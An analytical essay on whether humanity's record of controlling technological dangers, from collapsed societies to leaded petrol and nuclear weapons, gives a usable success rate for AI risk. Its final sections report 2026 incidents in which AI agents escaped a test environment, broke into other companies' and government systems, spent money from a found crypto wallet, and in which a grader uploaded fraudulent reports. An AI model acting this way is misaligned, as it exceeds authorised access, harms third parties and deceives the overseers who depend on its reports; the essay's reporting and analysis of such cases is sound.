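Newer research doesn't always favour climate over self-made causes. Diamond's examples also include the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest, who abandoned many settlements during a long drought in the thirteenth century. Hoyer and colleagues cite evidence that overpopulation, falling harvests and violence had weakened these communities before the drought began.

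### Kemp's dataset of states

Luke Kemp, who studies global risks at Cambridge, has tried to replace famous examples with a long list. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes start and end dates for more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties to 2021. Kemp combined several older databases, added 22 states and excluded 30 societies, including the Maya and Easter Island, that had very uncertain dates or might not have been states.

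The average state in Kemp's data lasted 326 years, while the average empire of more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then levelled off. This pattern fits Tainter's theory, but growing inequality or environmental damage could also explain it.

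However, states often end without collapsing. The dataset counts coups that brought in a new Chinese dynasty as endings, along with Rome's change from republic to empire. CSER, the Cambridge centre where Kemp developed the data, warns users that the current version does not separate such events from disasters. Kemp says that most states did not end in societal collapse. Scoring every ending as a failure would therefore put changes of government in the same category as mass deaths.

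Kemp (2025) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that even real collapses may have helped many of the people who lived through them. When Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, nobles became poorer, but ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common. Ten years after Somalia's government fell in 1991, deaths in childbirth were down by 30% and infant mortality by 24%. Wismayer reports in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, that people under Roman rule ended up eight centimetres shorter than expected from earlier trends, and grew taller again only after Rome's decline.

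These comparisons also have survivorship bias, because they measure only the people who survived. Famine probably killed more than 200,000 Somalis in the early 1990s, and none of them appear in the later health figures. After the Black Death killed up to half of Europe, many survivors earned more, but that does not mean the plague benefited the people alive in 1347. Kemp accepts that collapses can kill many people, and he expects a modern one to be far worse than past ones.

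### Why ruins attract attention

Archaeologists find palaces and pyramids more easily than farms, and a deserted city attracts more interest than a village whose people changed crops. Hoyer and colleagues write that research on past environmental crises usually focuses on a few well-known collapses. *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (2021), a review in *Nature*, also finds "numerous biases" in the field.

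This selection can make collapse look like the usual outcome. Suppose 200 societies damage their land, and 20 of them collapse while 180 adapt. If archaeologists study half of the societies that collapsed but only one in 20 of those that adapted, they will study ten collapses and nine adaptations. More than half of the studied societies will have collapsed, although only one in ten of all 200 did.

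The record also makes individual collapses look worse than they were, because the people who could write had the most to lose. Kemp's example is an Egyptian poem, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, which has more lines complaining that the poor have become rich than describing war or hunger. But small communities that died out without building in stone may be missing from the record, so nobody can say how large the overall bias is.

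Hoyer and colleagues have collected 169 past crises and scored each for 13 bad outcomes, such as civil war and mass death. Some societies suffered many of these and a few suffered none. This sample is much better than a handful of ruins, but it still misses societies that dealt with a problem before it became a crisis. Hoyer and colleagues also recommend examining all, or at least many, of the societies affected by the same change in climate, which would produce a list that works like the 1976 list of mutual funds.

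### Applying the criteria

A collapse belongs on a list of hard technological risks only if human technology created most of the danger. Easter Island's collapse meets this test because of deforestation, and the Maya collapse meets it in part. The collapse of Norse Greenland mostly does not, because overgrazing was one of the settlement's smaller problems. Rome is a doubtful case, since armies and tax systems are technologies only in a very loose sense.

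Collapsed societies are much harder to fit to the test of foresight, because the modern list covers dangers that somebody warned about. Kemp writes that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody alive at the time foresaw the fall of the great ancient empires. Some warnings may have gone unrecorded, and Easter Islanders must have noticed that trees were getting scarce. But without a dated warning, coders cannot judge how serious the danger looked beforehand or how long people took to act.

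To belong on the list, a collapsed society must also have been able to respond to the danger, because a disaster nobody could have stopped is not evidence of how well people control dangers. Tikopia and Tokugawa Japan show that premodern people could manage their land and forests. The Maya could store water and fight fewer wars, but they could not prevent drought.

Most of Diamond's societies were also small. The modern list's threshold is 10,000 possible deaths or serious injuries. Easter Island probably never had that many people, and Norse Greenland had at most about 5,000. The Maya and the Romans easily meet the threshold. If the threshold were a share of the population instead, Norse Greenland would qualify too, because it lost everyone.

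Finally, cases should be independent. The Maya lived in dozens of competing city-states, but the same droughts and wars affected many of them, so their collapse should count once. If a coder ignored this rule and added all 440 states in Kemp's dataset to the 14 modern dangers, the modern dangers would make up only 3% of the list.

| Society | Self-made technological danger | Known warning | Able to respond | Large enough |
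|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easter Island | Yes, but probably no crash | No | Yes | No |
| Maya | In part | No | In part | Yes |
| Norse Greenland | In small part | No | In part | Only by share of population |
| Western Roman Empire | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes |

### Whether science and treaties make the difference

An optimist can object that these societies are irrelevant anyway. Unlike the Maya and the Norse, modern societies have climate scientists and can call international conferences, so their chances should be better.

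The usual reply is that excluding societies without science and global institutions assumes that these are what save people, and that the remaining list cannot be used to test that assumption. The modern cases partly support each side. Without chemists, nobody would have connected spray cans with the ozone layer. But governments had good evidence that asbestos was dangerous for decades before they banned it, and science also produced nuclear weapons. Tokugawa Japan saved its forests without modern science or a treaty.

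Kemp adds that modern societies have weaknesses older ones lacked. When Rome's cities shrank, most people were already farmers, whereas more than half of the world now lives in towns. He also thinks the basic psychology behind war and collapse has not changed. Marten Scheffer similarly says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that the mechanisms that destabilized past societies "remain relevant today".

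The objection seems right about dangers that people can detect only with instruments. It is weaker for dangers that everyone can see but that continue because nobody wants to be the first to stop, such as overgrazing or an arms race.

### How admitting collapses changes the list

If tobacco counts as unresolved, the 14 modern dangers include six that people controlled, eight that are still open and no outright failures. Adding collapses as failures changes the totals as follows:

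| Collapses admitted | Controlled, out of all dangers | Controlled, out of closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 14 (43%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Maya only | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| All four | 6 of 18 (33%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The Maya collapse comes closest to qualifying for the list, but even it fails the test of foresight, so a strict coder should leave all four collapses off. Anyone who relaxes the rules to admit them should also admit premodern successes such as Tikopia and Tokugawa Japan. If all four collapses and those two successes are added, people controlled 8 of the 20 dangers on the list, or 40%, which is close to the rate without them.

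## How people who warn about AI choose their disasters

The best-known books that warn about AI take their disasters from modern science and industry, including Chernobyl, leaded petrol, lost space probes and a hydrogen bomb that exploded with more than twice the expected force. That list is as unrepresentative of how technology turns out as the optimists' list of successes, which includes the ozone layer, the year 2000 bug and the absence of nuclear war. But the writers mostly use these disasters to make points that don't depend on a representative sample.

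### Three uses of an example

A writer can use a past case in three ways:

- **As part of a base rate:** the case counts towards a claim about how often something happens, such as "people usually ignore warnings".
- **As proof that something can happen:** one real case refutes anyone who says that it never does.
- **As an illustration of a mechanism:** the case shows how a failure comes about, so that readers can recognise similar conditions elsewhere.

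Writers need a fair sample of cases only when they are estimating how often disasters happen. An engineering lecturer can show students the film of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisting apart in the wind in 1940 without claiming that most bridges collapse. One case is enough to prove that a kind of disaster can happen, provided the story is true. If the case is meant to illustrate a mechanism, that mechanism must also have worked as the writer describes and must operate in AI.

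Five of the best-known examples come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019).

| Example | Used by | Point | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space probes | Yudkowsky and Soares | Some faults appear only when it is too late to fix them | Mechanism |
| Chernobyl | Yudkowsky and Soares | A runaway process can be too fast for its operators | Mechanism |
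| Leaded petrol | Yudkowsky and Soares | Clever people can ignore clear warnings | Proof |
| Castle Bravo | Ord | Experts can get a vital calculation wrong | Proof |
| Rutherford and Szilard | Russell | Experts can wrongly call something impossible | Proof |

### Probes, reactors and leaded petrol

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build an AI far more intelligent than people, it will kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how they compare controlling such an AI with three unforgiving kinds of engineering. Defects in a space probe often show up only after launch. A nuclear reaction can speed up faster than people can respond, with little margin for error. In computer security, an intelligent attacker searches for the one case the defenders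 overlooked.

The records of Mars missions and power reactors are complete enough to give base rates, and the two rates are very different. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. Of the roughly 650 power reactors ever run, five had major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), which is fewer than one in 100. The base rate for reactors, even with Chernobyl included, would therefore support the optimists.

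It is harder to judge whether the mechanisms carry over to AI. In an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some comparisons make the problem look easier, but point out that nuclear weapons, unlike a superintelligent AI, cannot copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy. He notes that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of any future superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chatbots.

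The book's other cases are about human folly. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review*, the book uses leaded petrol to show that people can carry on for decades despite clear warning signs if nobody has final proof, and Chernobyl and the Titanic to show people refusing to believe in a disaster. A review in India's World, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells the story of Thomas Midgley, who took a holiday to recover from lead poisoning and then went back to promoting leaded petrol as safe. One such case is enough to answer the objection that nobody would be so foolish.

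Disasters chosen as warnings cannot show how people usually behave. When critics suggest that alarming incidents will make governments act before it is too late, Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". That is a claim about a base rate, which Kraus says would take a book of its own to assess. A fair test would have to include shocks that people handled well, such as the escape of SARS from a Beijing laboratory in 2004.

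### Castle Bravo and Rutherford

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Ord pairs this mistake with a correct calculation. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, physicists on the American bomb project calculated that a nuclear explosion could not set fire to the whole atmosphere. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes a later report that reached the same answer but still called further work "highly desirable". Ord traces the Bravo error to the same meeting, and concludes that the physicists got one of their two big calculations right and the other wrong. He says this does not imply a 50% chance that the atmosphere would burn, but that the record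 was not reliable enough to risk everyone's future on.

Ord's caution about the 50% is justified, since two calculations can't establish a rate, but his explanation of the error is weaker. He repeats the standard account, in which the designers failed to realise that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, would add to the explosion. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this account false. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and their modern calculations show that lithium-7 contributed little. Colleagues at Livermore, a second weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect the calculations made before the test had some other flaw, perhaps in how they treated materials under extreme pressure, and say that the real reason may never be fully understood.

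The Castle Bravo forecast was wrong whatever the cause, so it still proves that experts can be badly wrong about something vital. But it is no longer a good example of how they go wrong. If the flaw arose in the 1950s, it also has little to do with the meeting in Berkeley.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell uses the example against AI researchers who deny that their field can ever reach its long-term goals. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff while assuring the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. Russell claims only that it would be prudent to prepare for success, not that success is certain, and one mistaken expert is enough to support this limited claim.

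But Russell's moral, that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", sounds like a claim about what usually happens. To support it, he would also need to consider the cases in which experts correctly called something impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. Optimists can also use the moral to argue that people ingenious enough to build such an AI may be ingenious enough to control it.

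### Famines that did not come

Lists of disasters tend to leave out predicted disasters that never happened. The most famous is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Ehrlich. It points out that the world's population has since grown from three and a half billion to over eight billion, and that farming became more efficient faster than the population grew. There were famines in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but none on the scale Ehrlich predicted.

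Food shortage could still count as a real danger that people managed. Plant breeders had been developing much higher-yielding wheat, and Indian farmers were already sowing it when Ehrlich's book came out. His forecast was wrong either way, because he had said it was too late to prevent mass starvation. Fear of overpopulation also did harm. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review*, his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares, that the response included forcibly sterilising millions of people.

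Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) collects more of these predictions. Some people feared "cobalt bombs", which would have covered the Earth in long-lasting fallout, and others thought that industry would run out of metals or poison the planet. The essay is a useful corrective to a list of disasters, but it mixes failed predictions with two other kinds of case:

- **Managed dangers.** By Palladium's own account, rich countries cleaned up their air and rivers because they required industry to install the necessary equipment. Pollution was therefore a real danger that people reduced.
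- **Untested predictions.** Palladium includes nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause famine. It argues that smoke from oil fires in Kuwait in 1991 and from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did not behave as the models implied. That is evidence against the models, but only a nuclear war could test the prediction itself. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), another of its examples, expected growth to end within a hundred years, and that deadline is still decades away.

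A pessimist's list is also likely to omit frightening technologies that people brought under control, such as recombinant DNA and civil aviation.

### Why fear of grey goo faded

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if they escaped and kept copying themselves, they could consume all life on Earth, which people called "grey goo". Around 2005, campaigners still expected the technology within about ten years and wanted a single international body to control it.

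The fear faded mainly because nobody could build the machines. The physical and engineering obstacles were far greater than enthusiasts had expected. In 2004 Drexler himself and Chris Phoenix argued that tiny factories would not need parts that could roam and copy themselves, so nobody would have a good reason to make dangerous machines that could. Meanwhile "nanotechnology" came to mean more ordinary things, such as coatings and very fine powders.

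A warning about a new technology combines two predictions, that the technology will arrive and that it will then do great harm. The grey goo warning was wrong about arrival, so it is good evidence that people who worry about a technology can greatly overestimate how soon it will arrive, but very weak evidence about whether it would have been safe. Arrival is now much less doubtful for AI, because capable systems are in wide use and improving quickly. Grey goo doesn't count as a success for precaution either, since the danger would have gone away even if nobody had worried about it.

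In the late 1990s, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that a "dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief" about technology has guided each stage of his career. This record is a fair reason to discount his confidence, but it does not refute his arguments.

Tiny self-copying factories also appear in the book's story of how an AI might take over. Kraus doubts they would be easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people. The history of nanotechnology supports that doubt, but it shows only what human engineers found difficult.

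### Failure bias

Failure bias is the error of judging a whole group by its failures because its successes go unseen. It is the reverse of survivorship bias and can distort the record just as much. If people manage 60 of 100 dangers but writers are five times as likely to cite a failure as a success, readers will think about 77% of dangers end badly, when the true figure is 40%.

Disasters are easier to remember and report than safe operation. A meltdown has a date, a place and victims, while a reactor that runs safely for 40 years rarely makes the news. In 1979 the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared causes of death with coverage in two American newspapers. Diseases killed about 100 times as many people as murder, but the papers printed about three times as many articles about murder as about disease.

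Relying on vivid events can also make people worry too little. In his *Book Review* of *The Precipice*, Alexander says that people neglect dangers that have never happened, or haven't happened for a generation or two, because no example comes to mind. Vivid disasters probably make people overestimate how often past technologies ended badly, while the lack of any past human extinction may make them underestimate the risk of one.

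### One irreversible failure

Pessimists can reply that the success rate in overcoming dangers hardly matters if a single failure would kill everyone. In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz says he is "mostly relaxed" about problems such as deepfakes and job losses, because people can respond to them afterwards. But he argues that with superintelligent AI, the solution has to work on the first try.

This is a good argument about what is at stake, but it doesn't show how likely failure is. Suppose humanity faces ten dangers, any of which could end it. Humanity has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten if each has a 10% chance of ending it, and about a 99% chance if each has a 0.1% chance, even though one failure would be enough in both cases.

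Without a probability, the argument also applies to too many dangers. Astral Codex Ten lists several that some people consider urgent, including falling sperm counts, dying insects and a sudden acceleration of climate change. It may be hard to be more than 90% sure that any one of these fears is wrong, but a society that treated them all as emergencies would never do anything else.

The probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't come from past disasters. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. His reasoning, quoted in Alexander's *Book Review*, starts from experts' rough view that AI has a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task this century. His estimate then implies a chance of about one in five that such AI leads to catastrophe, which is his own judgement. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist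 they had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Ord and Yudkowsky know the same history, so the gap between 10% and 99.5% must come from their views about AI.

Much of that gap depends on whether engineers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that methods tested on AI too weak to kill everyone will fail on AI that can, just as tests on Earth can't guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between the two. If AI improves gradually, each generation could help make the next one safer, and past successes of trial and error would be relevant. First attempts can also succeed. India's first mission to Mars reached orbit in 2014, although its engineers could learn from decades of other countries' failures.

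If AI is so different from past technologies that their successes are irrelevant, most of their failures are irrelevant too. Humanity survived Chernobyl and leaded petrol, and had decades to correct its use of leaded petrol. A pessimist who dismisses the success with the ozone layer because people had time to learn cannot consistently count leaded petrol as evidence of how they will handle a danger that gives them no time.

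### Warners who cite successes too

Some people who warn about AI do include the evidence against them. When a member of the Canadian parliament's ethics committee asked about people who had feared earlier technologies, Malo Bourgon of MIRI agreed that many had been wrong. But he said some had been right, as with nuclear weapons, which "we treat very differently from the Internet", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He then argued that AI able to do the same kind of thinking as people would be "different in kind". This is a fair use of history because he concedes the false alarms and bases his case on the properties of AI.

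Ord also rejects popular fears when he finds the case for them weak. According to Alexander's *Book Review*, Ord dismisses overpopulation as a threat to human survival and says that losing every pollinating insect would cut world crop production by only 3–8%. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends the habit of ignoring speculative dangers until better evidence arrives. He says that this habit spared the world a far more drastic response to overpopulation, but also left it unprepared for Covid-19 in early 2020.

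Other people who warn about AI rely on past successes to support their own proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which countries would monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips and stop any research that could lead to superintelligence. Near the end of their book, they recall that many people after 1945 expected a nuclear war, and they take hope because it never happened. One campaigner for a pause in AI development cites the limits on nuclear and chemical weapons as proof that countries can restrict a technology.

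One case is enough to prove that restraint is possible, but judging whether a treaty on AI would probably work requires a base rate. That base rate must include the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme as well as the bans that countries obeyed. The two halves of the pessimists' case are also in tension. If people are as bad at responding to danger as the story of leaded petrol suggests, they are unlikely to agree on such a treaty and keep to it.

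## What success rate the list gives and how far it applies to AI

The 14 candidate dangers give only a rough estimate of the base rate needed to judge an AI treaty, because they are not a fair sample and the scores below are illustrative. Another careful coder would change some of the scores.

| Danger | Score | Another defensible score |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | Prevented | False alarm |
| Recombinant DNA | Prevented | False alarm |
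| Ozone depletion | Ended late | Prevented, if the danger was losing most of the layer |
| Leaded petrol | Ended late | None |
| Civil aviation | Ended late | None |
| Unsafe medicines | Ended late | None |
| Nuclear war | Unresolved | Failed, because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Nuclear proliferation | Unresolved | Prevented |
| Climate change | Unresolved | Failed |
| Antibiotic resistance | Unresolved | Failed |
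| Tobacco | Unresolved | Failed |
| Asbestos | Unresolved | None |
| Laboratory accidents | Unresolved | Ended late, or failed if Covid-19 came from a laboratory |
| Germline editing | Unresolved | None |

Of the dangers on the list, two were prevented, four ended late, eight are unresolved and none is counted as a failure. However, slow failures seldom have a date at which they can be counted as failures.

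### Four success rates from one set of scores

To turn the scores into a rate, a coder has to decide whether late control counts as success and what to do with the eight open cases. Those two decisions produce four different rates:

| What counts as success | Open cases | Successes | Simple rate | Rule of succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented only | Count as failures | 2 of 14 | 14% | 19% |
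| Prevented only | Leave out | 2 of 6 | 33% | 38% |
| Prevented or ended late | Count as failures | 6 of 14 | 43% | 44% |
| Prevented or ended late | Leave out | 6 of 6 | 100% | 88% |

The last column uses the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the rule gives

chance of success in the next case = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

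Laplace started by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. He then weighted each rate by how well it predicted the observed cases and took the average. This gives the same result as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and calculating the share of successes, which keeps a short run of successes from giving a rate of 100%. Six successes out of six give 88%, while 600 out of 600 would give 99.8%.

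The 38% in the second row is misleading because it leaves out all eight open dangers. Five of them (climate change, antibiotic resistance, tobacco, asbestos and laboratory accidents) have already done major harm, so they can never count as prevented. Leaving out only the other three gives 2 dangers prevented out of 11, or a success rate of 23% by the rule of succession.

Of the four figures, 44% seems the fairest estimate of how often people control such dangers at all. It counts open cases as failures, which would be harsh on a recent danger, but people have known about six of the eight open cases for more than 50 years. The 95% range around this estimate is 21% to 68%, so even a fair sample of this size could not show whether people control most hard technological risks or only a minority.

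The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that the next one will be like them. Nuclear war and proliferation are clearly not independent, and people disagree about whether AI is like the other cases.

### Why coding matters more than extra cases

Adding three more dangers to the list would raise the estimate from 44% to 53% if people had controlled all three, and lower it to 37% if they had controlled none. Leaving out the open cases doubles the original estimate of 44% to 88% without any new evidence. Reaching 88% by adding cases would take 56 more successes in a row.

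Disputes about single cases matter less than the rules, but together they can change the estimates. A generous coder could score ozone depletion and proliferation as prevented and laboratory accidents as ended late. The rule of succession would then give estimates of 31% for prevention and 56% for any control. A strict coder could remove the year 2000 bug and recombinant DNA as false alarms, which would leave no prevented cases and lower the two estimates to 7% and 36%.

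An optimist who reports a 100% success rate and a pessimist who reports 14% may therefore agree about what happened in all 14 cases. A reader can't interpret either figure without knowing the rules for coding a case as a success.

### If the first failure is irreversible

Gaining control of AI only after early disasters would still be valuable against many harms, but not where the solution has to work on the first try, as Mowshowitz argues it does for superintelligence. Air travel and medicines count as successes only because many people survived the early disasters and could introduce controls. The four late successes are therefore not evidence that we would avoid an irreversible failure, and the relevant estimate of the success rate is about 19%.

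That does not mean AI has an 81% chance of destroying humanity. The strict rate measures how often people acted before a danger had killed or seriously injured 1,000 people. To get from there to an irreversible disaster takes a second number:

chance of irreversible disaster = chance of major harm before control × chance that such harm is irreversible.

If the first number is 81%, the result is 0.8% when 1 in 100 such harms would be irreversible, and 41% when half would be. The list can't be used to estimate the share that would be irreversible, because humanity survived every harm on it.

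In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025), an engineer at Ontario Tech University, compares AI with nuclear technology because some AI failures could be "one-way doors". But he also argues that no past upheaval was a complete break and that new institutions eventually made each one governable. He expects AI to be "governable in its median effects, but potentially singular in its tail risks".

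His distinction between typical and extreme effects is useful, but his historical examples set a very low standard. The shifts he says societies absorbed include the Black Death and the Columbian exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. The Black Death killed up to half of Europe's population, and the diseases of the Columbian exchange killed most of the people of the Americas. If those shifts count as governable, calling a shift governable is little reassurance. Whole societies disappeared as a result of the Columbian exchange, so only the surviving societies can be said to have absorbed it.

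The distinction also explains why some of the disagreement about "normal" technology is smaller than it seems. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing "the median outcome" and have not tried to quantify probabilities. Someone could accept their whole account of the most likely future and still think there is a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster.

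### Whether small failures teach enough

The natural reply is that smaller failures will come first, and that people will learn from them, as airlines learned from crashes.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) makes this argument about an attack that came to light in July 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who was responsible. The essay argues that people should expect and "even welcome" such incidents because they expose weaknesses while doing little damage.

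Its precedent is the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that spread out of control in November 1988 and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The damage was accidental and limited. Five weeks later, a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University was announced to coordinate defence against future attacks.

But the team began with four part-time workers, some of whom knew nothing about security. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no such team, and building a network of them continued until about 2005. The essay itself warns that nothing like those 17 years will be available for AI.

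Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on learning from accidents than on society's capacity to cope. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends that policymakers "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts" instead of trying to prevent all harm. Under this policy, some harm will occur before policymakers react, so it works only if that harm is survivable. They think it will be, partly because the most important limits on an AI system are outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. In their view, controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In slides presenting the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan summed up preparation for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

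In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues added a reason to expect more time to learn from failures. Systems might improve too fast for that if AI could take over AI research, but in the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so the result may not last. They also expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that still work after a model has been misused or has malfunctioned.

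Learning from failures reduces the risk of an irreversible one only if the chance of failure falls faster than the share of failures that are irreversible rises. Suppose engineers halve the chance of a serious failure with each generation of AI, from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5%. If the irreversible share doubles each time, the chance of an irreversible failure stays the same. If that share instead rises tenfold each time, from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and 100%, the chance of an irreversible failure grows more than a hundredfold, from 0.04% to 5%, even as observers see fewer accidents.

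Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth for AI. That question is more worth debating than whether people learn from mistakes. They obviously do, although the first deaths in tetraethyl lead plants did not end the use of leaded petrol.

### What the nuclear comparison can supply

If no average over 14 dangers fits AI, perhaps one close relative would. Nuclear technology is the usual candidate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works also list differences that make it hard to transfer nuclear controls to AI:

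- Inspectors can count warheads and track uranium, but software is easy to copy and hard to detect.
- Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start.
- AI changes faster than treaties do.
- No event has produced agreement about AI's dangers in the way that Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

Some of these differences may be smaller than they look. One work argues that countries could verify an AI treaty about as well as they verify nuclear ones if they monitored advanced chips instead of software. Another points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Rival countries do not yet share an interest like that in AI. If that is right, someone who cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent needs to explain what would lead rivals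 to cooperate on AI.

Hatz still concludes that the comparison is valuable, because most of its uses don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which proposals failed, and makes radical ones, such as international control of a whole technology, easier to discuss. This is persuasive, although her selection rules favoured a positive verdict. She included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so researchers who found nothing to learn from the comparison were unlikely to be included.

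None of these uses gives a probability. Two of the works she reviews warn that nuclear history happened only once, that nobody can observe how else it would have gone, and that the surviving records may be biased.

One could defend the stronger claim that no class of past technologies resembles AI closely enough to give any probability. But this doesn't help optimists, because anyone who rejects the whole record can no longer use it to argue that people usually cope with new technologies. With no cases, the rule of succession gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50%, which expresses only ignorance.

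A less drastic option is to count each past danger as a fraction of a case. If each counts as a quarter of a case because AI resembles it only partly, the estimate for any control hardly changes, from 44% to 45%, but its 95% range widens from 21–68% to 11–83%. The estimate for prevention rises from 19% to 27% because weaker evidence leaves it closer to 50%. Reporting that wide range seems a more honest use of the record than giving a firm percentage or no estimate.

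### AI's own record in 2026

Direct evidence about AI can narrow the range, and some appeared in 2026. In September, OpenAI began publishing reports of its agents' misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework, starting with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, its disclosure page listed 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an internal model got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to finish a task. Both models expressed doubts in their working text about whether the action was ethical or permitted, but took it anyway.

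Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, rejects the word "rogue" but agrees that the systems pose risks. The label matters little for judging control, since the agents did things that nobody had authorised and nobody stopped them at the time.

Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. The AI grader that scored the hospital-data task did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong. Yoshua Bengio has argued that such graders lead models to cheat more often, because the models are rewarded for undetected cheating. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

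These incidents are discouraging about how well problems are detected, but more encouraging about how well they are corrected. None of those described came close to a threshold of 1,000 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary external controls like these. But OpenAI, a leading company, adopted them only after a series of break-ins, which suggests that control is harder in practice than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

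A list made in mid-October can include only those October incidents that somebody found quickly. So although OpenAI took months to find many of the June incidents and published the one of 6 October within ten days, these dates are not good evidence of progress. The comparison will be fair only when investigators have had as long to look for October's incidents as they had for June's.

The 19 incidents are also only those that one company looked for, found and chose to publish. As with laboratory accidents, the organisation with the longest list may simply be the most open. Outsiders have had limited access. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of the inquiry by METR and Redwood, two AI safety research groups. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company let them examine only the attack itself, not the agents' earlier attempts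 to break out of the test environment.

**The Australian Medicare breach** is the clearest example of delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the government released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending hacks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
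| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

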